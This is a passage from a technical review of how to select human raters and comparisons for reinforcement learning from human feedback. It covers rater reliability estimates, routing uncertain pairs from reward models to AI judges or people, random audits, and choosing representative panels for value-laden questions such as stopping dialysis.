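| Rater only | 2.16 | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Neither (random choice) | 3.30 | 68.71 | 69.27 |

In the simulation, choosing both the rater and the comparison cut the error by more than half compared with choosing them at random. Most of the improvement came from choosing the comparison. But the estimates were not very good. The five true weights were all 0.5 or −0.5, so guessing zero for all of them would have given an error of only 1.12. The learned weights could still put answers in roughly the right order, but they were a poor guide to how far apart the answers were.

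On PRISM, choosing both the comparison and the rater gained 1.03 points with batches of 50 and 0.51 points with batches of 100. Both gains were statistically significant but small. Each question had only a few answers to pick from, which limited how much any method could gain. Choosing only the comparison, which had helped so much in the simulation, did worse than random choice with both batch sizes. Choosing only the rater did better than random choice with the smaller batches and slightly worse with the larger ones.

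The paper does not explain why choosing comparisons hurt. One possibility is that the method fills each batch with the highest-scoring combinations, which may be very similar to one another. Another is that real preferences don't fit a weighted sum of fixed features as well as simulated ones do, so the comparisons the method scores as most informative are not actually the most informative.

The reward models were also tested on parts of RewardBench, a standard benchmark. With batches of 50, choosing both raised accuracy on one set of everyday instructions from 79.0% to 90.6%. On code in six programming languages, accuracy ranged from about 1 point worse than random choice to about 5 points better, depending on the language and batch size.

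The PRISM result is best read as a simulation built from real data. People provided PRISM's scores and the scores in the final test, but each comparison in the dataset includes only one person's verdict. If the method chooses to ask someone from a different group, the dataset doesn't contain that person's answer. The paper describes the preferences in this experiment as following the choice formula, with β values that the researchers had already estimated. The result therefore doesn't show that the people the method chose would have given the answers the formula predicts.

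The researchers estimated those β values from PRISM comparisons before they started counting the 5,000 labels. To make the estimation possible, they set every group's β to 1 on the first topic, which assumes that all the groups are equally reliable there. With 14 groups and 22 topics, that left 294 values to estimate, with about 115 comparisons for each if they used the whole training set. A developer with no existing comparisons would have to buy those labels too, and they could easily cost more than the method saves.

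In a further experiment, three language models (Qwen2.5, Yi-1.5 and GLM-4) rated comparisons from two other public datasets. Unlike the people in PRISM, these raters could answer any question the method selected, and their answers didn't have to follow the choice formula. The full method again produced the most accurate reward models. This is better evidence that choosing raters can work when the formula is only approximately right, though the raters were three models rather than people.

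All these experiments drew on a fixed pool of answers, and choosing labels well from an old pool doesn't solve the problem of distribution shift. None trained a policy and then chose new raters for its new answers. Liu and colleagues leave online training for future work.

### Keeping track of reliability

To use any of these methods during training, a developer needs an up-to-date estimate of each rater's β. Freedman and colleagues suggest having every rater judge the same pair of answers, one of which is known to be better, many times or in many equivalent versions. If a rater picks the better answer with probability p, then ln(p/(1 − p)) equals β times the gap between the answers. Because the gap is the same for everyone, the results put all the raters on one scale. A rater who is right 92% of the time scores 2.4 and one who is right 62% of the time scores 0.5, so the first rater's β is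 about five times the second's.

In a test on two simulated raters, with β values of 0.01 and 1, the average squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25 on a scale where the better rater scores 1. That is accurate enough to tell a competent rater from one who is guessing, but not to choose between two competent ones. Human raters would also remember a pair they had already judged, so a developer would need a set of similar pairs.

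Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, tried to predict reliability from a rater's background, using 42,306 real comparisons from PRISM. Being somewhat familiar with language models raised estimated reliability (β) by 0.20 relative to the comparison group, and being aged 55 to 64 raised it by 0.28. Fluency in English raised it by only 0.01. But the method learns a single reward for everyone, so a group whose tastes differ from the rest can look unreliable. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates could lead a program to stop asking certain groups.

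The estimates also go out of date. Active Teacher Selection and Dual Active Learning both treat β as fixed, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may change over time. Even if the raters stay the same, their reliability can change because the answers do. A β measured on the early policy's short, clumsy answers may be far too high for the later policy's more polished ones. According to Ghosal's results, overestimating β is worse than underestimating it.

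Liu and colleagues tested their method with inflated β values, adding random amounts of up to 3 to values that ranged from 0 to 2, and its performance held up. But they describe using the inflated values to choose comparisons and raters. That choice affects only which labels the program collects, whereas the harm that Ghosal and colleagues found comes from using a wrong β to interpret the labels.

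Active selection can also hide the problem. Once the program classes a rater as uninformative, it stops sending them comparisons, so it collects no evidence that the rater has improved or is better suited to the new answers. A developer could guard against this by sending a small share of comparisons to raters at random and by repeating anchor items with known answers.

### Raters who are fooled

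Active Teacher Selection and Dual Active Learning both assume that β is zero or more, so raters in their models can do no worse than chance. Real raters did worse than chance on one version of Wen and colleagues' reading task. If raters pick the better of two answers only 45% of the time and the gap between the answers is 1, the formula gives a β of −0.2.

In principle, a rater who is wrong 92% of the time is exactly as informative as one who is right 92% of the time, because the information formula squares β and p(1 − p) stays the same when p and 1 − p are swapped. But the program has to reverse the verdicts of a rater with a negative β, so it needs the correct sign. If it uses 0.2 for a rater whose β is −0.2, it draws the wrong conclusion from the labels, and collecting more of them increases its confidence in that conclusion.

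The labels alone don't determine the sign, because reversing the sign of every rater's β and of every gap leaves their products, and therefore the predicted choices, unchanged. If generalists prefer one answer and specialists prefer the other, the labels fit equally well whether the generalists were fooled or the specialists are wrong. Choosing between these explanations requires information already known to be reliable, such as questions with known answers.

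The PRISM study by Liu, Lu and Sun allows reliability to be negative, and makes estimation possible by fixing part of the reliability function in advance. But reliability in that model depends on who the rater is, whereas whether a rater is fooled depends mostly on the answer. A person may judge nine ordinary answers well and be fooled by the tenth. Any model with one β per person, or one per person and subject, averages over all ten answers, which makes that person look like a fairly good rater.

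*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* replaces β with a table for each rater, which gives the probability of each label for each possible truth. A table can represent a rater who consistently makes the same error, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. The same table still applies to all of that rater's labels, so the tenth answer poses the same difficulty.

Estimating β from data offers some protection. Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β improved learning even when people had systematic biases, because the program learned to rely less on their choices. If a program that can't use negative values of β could compare a fooled rater's labels with the truth, it would set β to zero and ignore them. Without that comparison, it has to rely mostly on agreement among the raters, and may trust the ones who were fooled over the one who spotted the error.

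## The case for AI judges with people for the uncertain cases

Most comparisons in a training run may not need a person. If one answer about a train timetable is right and the other is garbled, a reward model or an AI judge will usually pick the right one. The developer can have machines label pairs like that and keep human time for the pairs machines can't settle.

The savings could be large. At $28 an hour and three minutes each, 100,000 human comparisons cost $140,000. If people judged only the hardest tenth, the same money would pay for specialists at $250 an hour. But the plan works only if the developer can tell which of the AI judge's labels are likely to be wrong.

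### Measuring uncertainty

The simplest measure of uncertainty uses the choice formula to convert a reward model's scores for two answers into the probability that a rater would prefer the first. A probability near 50% marks the comparison as uncertain. The answers may be about equally good, in which case even a perfect reward model would predict 50%, or the reward model may have had too little training data on similar answers, which makes its prediction unreliable.

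Training several reward models helps separate these cases. Suppose a developer trains ten on the same labels from different random starting points. If all ten predict 50%, the pair is probably a near-tie. If five predict 95% and five predict 5%, the average is still 50%, but the reward models have learned different rules, and a label would show which are wrong. Researchers call uncertainty from real near-ties *aleatoric* and uncertainty from missing data *epistemic*.

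A typical round of training then goes like this:

1. The policy produces two or more answers to each prompt.
2. One or more reward models score the answers, and the developer calculates how uncertain each comparison is.
3. The most uncertain comparisons go to a trusted labeller, ideally a person, for what researchers call *gold* labels.
4. The reward model supplies *silver* labels for the rest.
5. The developer refits the reward model on the gold labels, trains the policy on both kinds, and starts again with the new policy's answers.

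### Letting the reward model label the rest

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of this loop. In one task, the policy had to fit as many of 30 common words as possible into a short text. A policy trained on 5,600 gold labels and 64,000 silver ones did better than one trained on the same number of gold labels alone. The reward model needed fresh gold labels to stay accurate on new answers. But choosing the closest pairs for gold labeling generally worked no better than choosing pairs at random, and in one task it worked worse. The gain therefore seems to have come from the silver labels rather than from using uncertainty to choose pairs.

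*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found that policies trained on close pairs, where the two answers had the smallest gap in predicted quality, beat those trained on random pairs. Training on the pairs with the largest gaps gave the worst results. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, wrote eight answers to each prompt, which gives 28 possible pairs. The researchers sent one pair per prompt to a reward model that stood in for human raters, and discarded the others. Over three rounds, choosing close pairs kept improving the policy, while the gains from random pairs faded.

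Yang's team also found it slightly better to spend more of the labelling budget in early rounds, since later answers depend on how good the early training was. This advice is less clear-cut with real raters, because their job gets harder as the answers improve. An experiment that replaces them with an unchanging stand-in can't show the benefit of saving money for slower judgments later.

The same experiments show a risk in having machines label the rest. The policy's own ranking matched the stand-in's verdict on only 63% of the pairs with the largest predicted gaps, compared with 55% of the closest pairs. If the developer had used that ranking to label the pairs with the largest gaps, more than a third of the labels would have been wrong by the stand-in's standard.

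*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, November 2026) gives better evidence for routing by uncertainty. The policy writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each of several reward models votes for the best one. If the votes are widely spread, the prompt goes to the trusted labeller. If they mostly agree, the reward models label a pair of answers themselves. The threshold adapts to each batch, so the researchers don't have to decide in advance what share of prompts to send to the trusted labeller. The reward models' "silver" labels train only the policy, because reward models that learned from their own labels would reinforce their own mistakes.

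The table compares AERO with ordinary online training, which sends a pair to the labeller for every prompt, and with SEA, an earlier method that also mixes in machine labels. Scores are win rates, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of how well models follow instructions. The number of gold labels is in brackets.

| Method | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
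|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online training | 12.9 (64,000) | 40.5 (38,400) | 8.8 (64,000) |
| SEA | 14.2 (45,300) | 44.4 (27,300) | 11.5 (45,300) |
| AERO | 15.3 (31,500) | 44.4 (18,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |

AERO used less than half as many gold labels as ordinary training and scored higher on all three models, though it clearly beat SEA only on Qwen. The researchers also tried sending the same share of prompts to the labeller at random. Over three runs on the smallest model, random selection gave a lower average win rate at every budget, so the measure of uncertainty did matter here. Their labeller was another reward model that always gave the same verdict on the same pair, which they acknowledge people don't do.

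### Whether near-ties are worth asking about

AERO drops pairs that the reward models rate as near-ties, roughly those with predictions between 29% and 71%, including many that Yang's method would choose. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues instead that near-ties are the most informative pairs because they are the most ambiguous. The information formula β²p(1 − p) supports this, since for a given rater it is largest when p is 50%. The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee on how many labels its method needs and reports more accurate reward models.

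Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that uncertain pairs can be a poor choice for training a policy. They had 30 language models answer the same prompts, then had an AI judge label selected pairs of answers. Choosing the most uncertain pairs raised a policy's average score on four benchmarks by 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random pairs raised it by 0.046. Two methods that selected pairs with a large predicted gap in quality raised it by 0.120 and 0.127. With one of these methods, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs improved the policy more than 60,000 random ones. The choice of pairs had less effect on reward models, whose benchmark score rose by 0.297 with the most uncertain pairs, 0.278 with random pairs, and 0.312 and 0.339 with the large-gap methods.

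These results conflict less than they seem to. When answers come from 30 models of very different sizes, some are much worse than others, so a large predicted gap is often real. Yang's answers all came from one policy, and many of its large predicted gaps were wrong. The labels also serve two purposes. A policy trained directly on pairs seems to learn best from clear examples of better and worse answers, while a reward model needs labels where its predictions are unreliable. AERO combines both approaches, asking the labeller about disputed prompts and giving silver labels to the clearest pair on each of the others.

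People are also least reliable on near-ties. Yang and colleagues treated every label as equally expensive, and they acknowledge that this ignores how much harder some pairs are to judge. A developer with a small budget for human labels should therefore probably spend it on pairs where several reward models make confident but conflicting predictions, and leave most near-ties unlabelled.

### Routing to a stronger model

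In the most detailed test of a routing rule, uncertain pairs go to an AI judge instead of a person. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on 6,766 human comparisons. The model read both answers together and predicted which was better. It also produced an uncertainty score, which measured how far its internal representation of the pair was from those of the training data. If the score was below a threshold, the reward model's prediction stood. Otherwise, the pair went to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before giving a verdict.

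The rule ignores how close the prediction is to 50%. The researchers reasoned that a stronger judge can supply missing knowledge but can't do much about a real tie. They compared the rule with sending the same number of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 at random, on two benchmarks with known answers. RM-Bench is harder because its answers differ in style as well as in correctness. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

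| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 (RewardBench / RM-Bench) | RewardBench, by uncertainty | RewardBench, at random | RM-Bench, by uncertainty | RM-Bench, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 9.2% / 10.7% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 24.1% / 26.7% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 42.5% / 44.1% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, uncertainty routing achieved 86% of the improvement available from DeepSeek-R1 with 42.5% of the calls. On RM-Bench, it achieved 69% with a similar share of the calls. Routing reduced time less than it reduced calls because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs. The RewardBench run took 609 seconds, compared with 541 for random pairs and 1,113 for sending all pairs.

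The effect on a trained policy was modest. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, training with the reward model alone gave a win rate of 28.1%. Sending 18.3% of the pairs to the judge raised it to 29.8%, while sending a similar number of random pairs gave 28.5%. One run with random routing scored 26.5%, below the run with no judge, which suggests differences of a point or two could be noise.

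*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) chooses among several reward models by predicting which is most likely to judge a given pair correctly. Choosing human raters by expertise poses the same problem.

### When the last stop is a person

Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with people would change how training runs as well as its price. The judge could handle 200 requests a minute, so training could wait for its verdicts. The run that sent 18.3% of pairs to the judge made 21,363 calls. People would need about 1,070 hours to make that many judgments at three minutes each, which is too long for training to wait. The developer would have to collect human labels in batches and use them to refit the reward model, so that each label also improved later scores. Xu and colleagues used each verdict only once. As next steps, they suggest adding such labels to the reward model's training data and sending the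 most uncertain pairs to people.

Xu's system also treats the judge's verdict as almost certain unless the judge declares a tie. A quick human judgment of a hard pair doesn't deserve that much trust. If a rater is right 62% of the time, training on the verdict as though it were certain would push the policy the wrong way on more than a third of these pairs. The developer should treat the verdict as a noisy label and ask more than one person when the answer matters.

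A stronger model usually has knowledge that the reward model lacks, but another generalist rater may not. An uncertainty score can show when to ask a person, but the developer still has to decide whom to ask, either by matching the rater's expertise to the subject or by choosing the comparison and the rater together.

Few studies choose which comparisons people should label and which an AI should label. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses human labels for a limited number of selected comparisons and AI labels for the rest, aiming to represent the preferences of several different personas. It also describes HyPER, a 2025 method by Miranda and colleagues, which predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on each of several mixtures of human and AI labels, then chooses the best mixture. The HyPER experiments covered reward models and picking the best of several finished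 answers, but did not establish whether the benefit carries over to training a policy.

### Using human labels to guide AI judges

A human label can do more than settle a single case. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human labels to find a reward model's mistakes and to show AI judges how to label similar pairs. Their first stage had eight rounds:

1. The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by AI judges and tested it on pairs labelled by people.
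2. For each human-labelled pair that the reward model got wrong, software looked up eight similar unlabelled pairs. For pairs it got right, the software looked up fewer, depending on how confident the prediction was.
3. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their instructions.

The first stage produced about a million preference pairs. In the second stage, the reward model and the AI judges filtered tens of millions of existing pairs with no further human work. The final dataset had 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on it averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model.

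In the team's first round, filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while having people filter them raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points. The AI judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably raise the score by more than 0.1.

How people worked mattered as much as whether people were involved. When raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. When they also had AI-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1 points. With the full protocol, which added search engines, AI assistants and rules for checking facts and code, it was 3.2. The three sets of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the smallest gain may not be real, but that difference is unlikely to explain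 the largest. The Skywork team let raters use language models, which NVIDIA banned, as long as the rater made the final decision, so Skywork's best "human" labels were partly produced by AI.

### Whether AI judges can replace specialists

If AI judges were as good as specialists, a developer could send uncertain pairs to them instead of to people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to check. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. The test leaves out each person in turn and compares how well that person and the AI judge agree with the others. Because people cost more, the judge can do slightly worse and still win. It passes if it has statistically significant wins against at least half of the people.

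The researchers ran the test on ten datasets with six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets, but none passed on MT-Bench, the dataset most like preference training, where experts compare two chatbot conversations. This failure doesn't show that the models were much worse judges than the experts, because GPT-4o matched the experts' majority 68% of the time and two experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. When experts disagree that much, it is hard for any judge to pass.

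Results also varied within a single field. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed when judging colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A model may therefore pass on a subject overall and still be unfit to judge part of it.

The test measures agreement with the group, so passing it doesn't show that a judge is correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when labels are categories, the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority vote. If a persuasive wrong answer fools most of the raters, a judge scores better by making the same mistake than by spotting the error.

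*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models against labels that specialists had agreed on in finance, law and biomedicine. The tasks were multiple-choice labelling rather than comparisons, with 200 items from each of five datasets. When asked directly, four models averaged between 64% and 69%. The best score on a set of legal contracts was 86.5%, but no model scored above 47% this way on another legal dataset. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered all four averages, and models built for long reasoning did only slightly better.

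Tseng's team also had three models discuss their labels. Accuracy rose and the models ended in almost complete agreement, but they were still often wrong. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its label even when the others had the right one. If a developer sends a comparison to a person only when the AI judges disagree, a discussion that brings the judges to agreement will also keep many of the errors from reaching a person.

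These models are all old now, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current judges can do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a more recent test from AI safety research, where good judgment is hard to check. Experienced researchers rated proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that the researchers preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost all the models tested were within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

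With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models. But it suggests that a model can be very capable at other work and still judge research proposals poorly. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals in a pair answered different prompts. When both answered the same prompt, models may have given too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

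The human figure also needs careful reading, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that researchers felt strongly about and scored at least two points apart out of five. Before the discussion and the filtering, the researchers' estimated agreement was 53%. Specialists therefore did better than machines on pairs that specialists found clear, which is weaker evidence about the uncertain pairs a router would send them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* thought that both the researchers and the model had too little to work with. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal and believed that the model had no web search.

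### Confident mistakes and random audits

The main objection to routing by uncertainty is that an AI judge can be confident and wrong. If raters fell for a certain kind of false answer early on, every reward model trained on their labels will tend to score such answers highly. The reward models will then agree, and the comparison won't be sent to a person. Anthropic's reward model scored the confident answer with the wrong number of electors much higher than the other answer, so a rule that sends people only the pairs with close scores would not have sent them that one.

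Training makes these cases more common because it favours whatever scores highly. Measuring how far an answer is from the training data, as Xu's team did, offers some protection against unfamiliar answers. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more appealing style, their reward model was right 44.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Sending about 44% of all RM-Bench pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 65.3% when the pairs were chosen by uncertainty and to 59.1% when they were chosen at random. Sending every pair gave 78.9%, so many of the reward model's mistakes must have been in pairs below the uncertainty threshold.

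On RewardBench's safety questions, uncertainty routing did no better than random routing. At the largest share of calls, uncertainty routing reached 90.0% and random routing reached 91.6%. The random figure was partly luck, since it is higher than DeepSeek-R1's own 91.1%, but random routing should still average about 90.1%.

The best reply to the objection is an audit, in which people also judge a random sample of the comparisons the machine labelled confidently. Suppose a machine labels 90,000 comparisons in a round and people check 400 of them. If 40 labels are wrong, the error rate is about 10%, give or take 3 points. The precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on how many labels the machine produced. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a mistake that affects 1% of comparisons.

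Rare subjects need their own samples. If one comparison in 200 is about drug doses, a sample of 400 will contain about two of them, too few to learn much from. The developer could separately draw 50 comparisons on that subject and weight the results when estimating the overall error rate.

Hurried generalists who approve a persuasive wrong answer during training will approve it in an audit too, so the audit sample should go to people with more time, better tools or professional knowledge. At fifteen minutes each, 400 checks take 100 hours, which costs $2,800 with generalists at $28 an hour and $25,000 with specialists at $250. Either audit costs far less than labelling the whole round the same way.

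The developer also should not count every disagreement as a machine error. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the auditor is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 26% of comparisons, and the auditor will be wrong in more than two thirds of those. Somebody has to recheck each disagreement before counting it against the machine.

The labels from an audit are also useful for training. In *D2PO*, random pairs were usually about as useful as uncertain ones. Random pairs also make a fairer test set, because a reward model tested only on the pairs it was uncertain about will look worse than it is. When the audit finds a confident mistake, the developer can look for similar comparisons and have people or guided AI judges label them, as the Skywork team did. The policy's answers keep changing, so each round needs a new sample.

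## The case for choosing raters by their standing to decide

People who know all the medical facts still disagree about whether a chatbot should mention stopping treatment when a dying man's daughter asks what to do next. More skilled raters would disagree too, and an audit can't settle the question as it can catch an AI judge that approves a wrong drug dose. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that, for such judgments, developers should choose raters who have a claim to decide rather than the most skilled ones. Raters usually have that claim because they represent the population that will have to live with the model's behavior.

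### Three roles for a rater

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* separates three reasons a developer might have for acting on a rater's judgment.

In the *extension* role, raters apply the developers' judgment to cases the developers don't have time to review. A developer who thinks a label is wrong can overrule it. In the *evidence* role, raters know something the developers don't, so ignoring them would be irrational. Their evidence may concern a fact, such as a safe dose, or a community's views, such as whether its members find a word offensive. In the *authority* role, the raters' decision counts because of who they are. They can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer, as a legislature does.

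An individual crowdworker has no such authority. The paper suggests that a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. A developer who recruits a representative panel and then drops the members who disagree with company policy has returned raters to the extension role, even if it publicly claims otherwise.

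The first three columns of the table follow the paper. The last extends its reasoning to a policy whose answers change during training.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to combine labels | When to replace raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Usually one verdict per pair, with disagreement treated as noise | When they stop matching the developers' verdicts on the new answers |
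| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Usually one verdict per pair | When the answers move beyond what they know |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Keep the share of raters who chose each answer | When the model starts serving a different community |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | A rule that people can accept as fair, such as majority vote | When their term ends or the affected population changes, but never because of how they voted |

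Low agreement between raters is a warning sign when their labels are used for extension or as evidence about a fact. But when raters speak for a population, their labels should reflect any disagreement within it.

Citizens don't lose their standing to decide when a model's answers move into medicine and become more technical. They may need a briefing and other people to check the medicine, but the developer has no reason to replace them with doctors. On the specialist view, the same move would be a reason to change raters.

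### A question about stopping dialysis

Suppose a model that used to decline questions about end-of-life care starts answering them. A woman writes that her father has kidney failure, is exhausted, and is thinking of stopping dialysis. She asks what would happen and what he should do.

If raters took the extension role, the developers would write a guideline, label some pairs of answers themselves, and hire people who reproduce those labels. This is quick, and it is clear who is responsible if the advice does harm. But a few people at one company would set the tone of the advice for every family that asks. The raters would also have no judgment to extend if the developers had never thought about dialysis.

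Kidney specialists and palliative care nurses could supply evidence about how long people usually live after stopping, what symptoms to expect and how well drugs control them. Bereaved families could say which wording feels cruel. None of this evidence determines whether the father should stop.

That choice belongs to him, and even a representative panel has no claim to make it. A panel could, however, decide how the model should treat everyone who asks. It might want the model to lean toward prolonging life, or to set out every medically acceptable course without recommending one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model *Overton pluralistic* if it presents a spectrum of reasonable responses. If the panel chose this approach, raters would judge which of two answers describes both courses more fairly, rather than compare an answer that favors stopping with one that favors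 continuing.

Some matters are better left out of training. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) discuss how a country could write and revise the principles for its own language model. They would mark a principle "underdetermined" when legal systems conflict, and have the model follow the law that applies where it is used. Assisted dying is a natural candidate, since it is legal in only some countries.

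### What a broad pool shows

Liu and colleagues tested their method of choosing raters on PRISM, a dataset drawn from an unusually broad pool of people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people born in 75 countries were recruited through the research platform Prolific. The researchers drew samples of 300 in Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. The pool still leaned toward white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English.

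Participants first described in their own words how an AI should behave. Most then held two conversations about anything they liked, two about their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models replied to each opening message in 50 words or fewer, and the participant scored every reply on a slider. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

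Participants mostly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were far more divided on whether it should reflect their values, with an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. The models' rankings also depended on who was judging. Compared with the overall ranking, one model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa.

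Some of this is noise, because even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. People also chose their own topics, so a model could rank lower with a group that asked harder questions. But people who asked nearly the same thing still preferred different replies. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups choose a model. They drew small groups from the data, used each group's average scores to select one model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 10 or 20 selected a poor model more often than groups of 100. All-male groups tended to select models that suited other people less well. In the American data, groups of 100 white participants selected models that suited the population as a whole better than those selected by representative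 groups, but suited people who were not white less well. A developer who tracked only average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white groups.

No model was the first choice of a majority of participants. In the American data, even the most popular model would have been chosen first only 45% of the time against three random rivals, compared with 25% by chance.

### What pooling conceals

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that a broad pool of raters doesn't help much if the developer then reduces their judgments to a single winner. Its example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and in 1963 it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Either year can be a good answer, but a reward model trained on the winning year learns to score that year higher.

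Twenty Malaysians judged AI-written answers to 107 prompts about value-laden local topics. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who could accept as many answers as they liked. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more judges. Keeping only the top answer to those prompts would have discarded others that most of the judges accepted.

Leniency alone could produce that figure, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The judges accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, at least two of the three judges would have accepted any given answer 72% of the time, and two or more answers would have met that standard on about 80% of the prompts. The judges' written reasons are more persuasive. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted an answer with practical advice,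 and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Those two judges could not have reported that both answers were acceptable if they had been required to pick one.

Keeping every vote doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose 60% of a panel prefers answers about dialysis that begin with comfort care, and 40% prefers ones that begin with ways to continue treatment. In the choice formula with β = 1, this split means a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the penalty for moving away from the starting policy has a strength of 0.1, training aims for a policy that multiplies the starting odds of the majority's answer by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A policy that started out giving both answers equally often would end up giving the majority's answer 98% of the time. A developer who wants to serve both groups has to reward answers that cover both approaches,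 or let users tell the model which they prefer.

### Whether the pool changes the trained model

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), is the most direct test of changing the pool of raters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales, for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They then trained copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

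Copies trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than copies trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on White raters' rather than Black raters' raised it by 4.6. These effects were consistent across the seven models but small compared with the effect of training itself, which cut toxicity by about 24 points when the team used everyone's ratings.

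The AI judge that scored the trained models, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its standard for emotional awareness may be closer to one group's than another's. The experiment is good evidence that who is in the rater pool affects a model's behavior. It doesn't show that one group's ratings were better, though the paper describes the differences as improvements.

The way Ali and colleagues combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they were. Toxicity fell by 24.2 points when they kept every rating, 22.9 when they averaged each answer's ratings, 15.8 when they took the majority's rating, and 3.9 when they used only unanimous ratings. The last drop was probably so small in part because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, which left little to train on. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging also reduced the data, to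 one rating per answer, and did nearly as well as keeping every rating.

Changing the raters achieves little if the answers they compare all express the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that 21 models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences along two broad dimensions of values. For example, when someone tells a chatbot about a loss, some people would want it to offer religious comfort and others would not. If both candidate answers are secular, the ratings can't reveal this disagreement, whoever the raters are.

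Only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included one with traditional values. Asking a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Policies fine-tuned on the more varied answers beat the original model in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons on the intended value, while those trained on ordinary samples stayed near 50%. An AI judge supplied the labels in that test, so the results show what a model can learn from varied answers rather than what a human panel would choose. Before paying for a panel on the dialysis question, the developer should check that the policy produces answers the panel could meaningfully choose between.

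In *PRISM-X*, a follow-up to PRISM, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on the pooled PRISM scores. Two years after the first study, they brought back 530 of its participants to compare this model with the original Llama model, without telling them which was which. The participants' odds of ranking the pooled model first were about 1.6 times their odds of ranking the original first. A version adapted to each participant scored only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled model, so pooling the scores of such different people did not produce a compromise that nobody liked.

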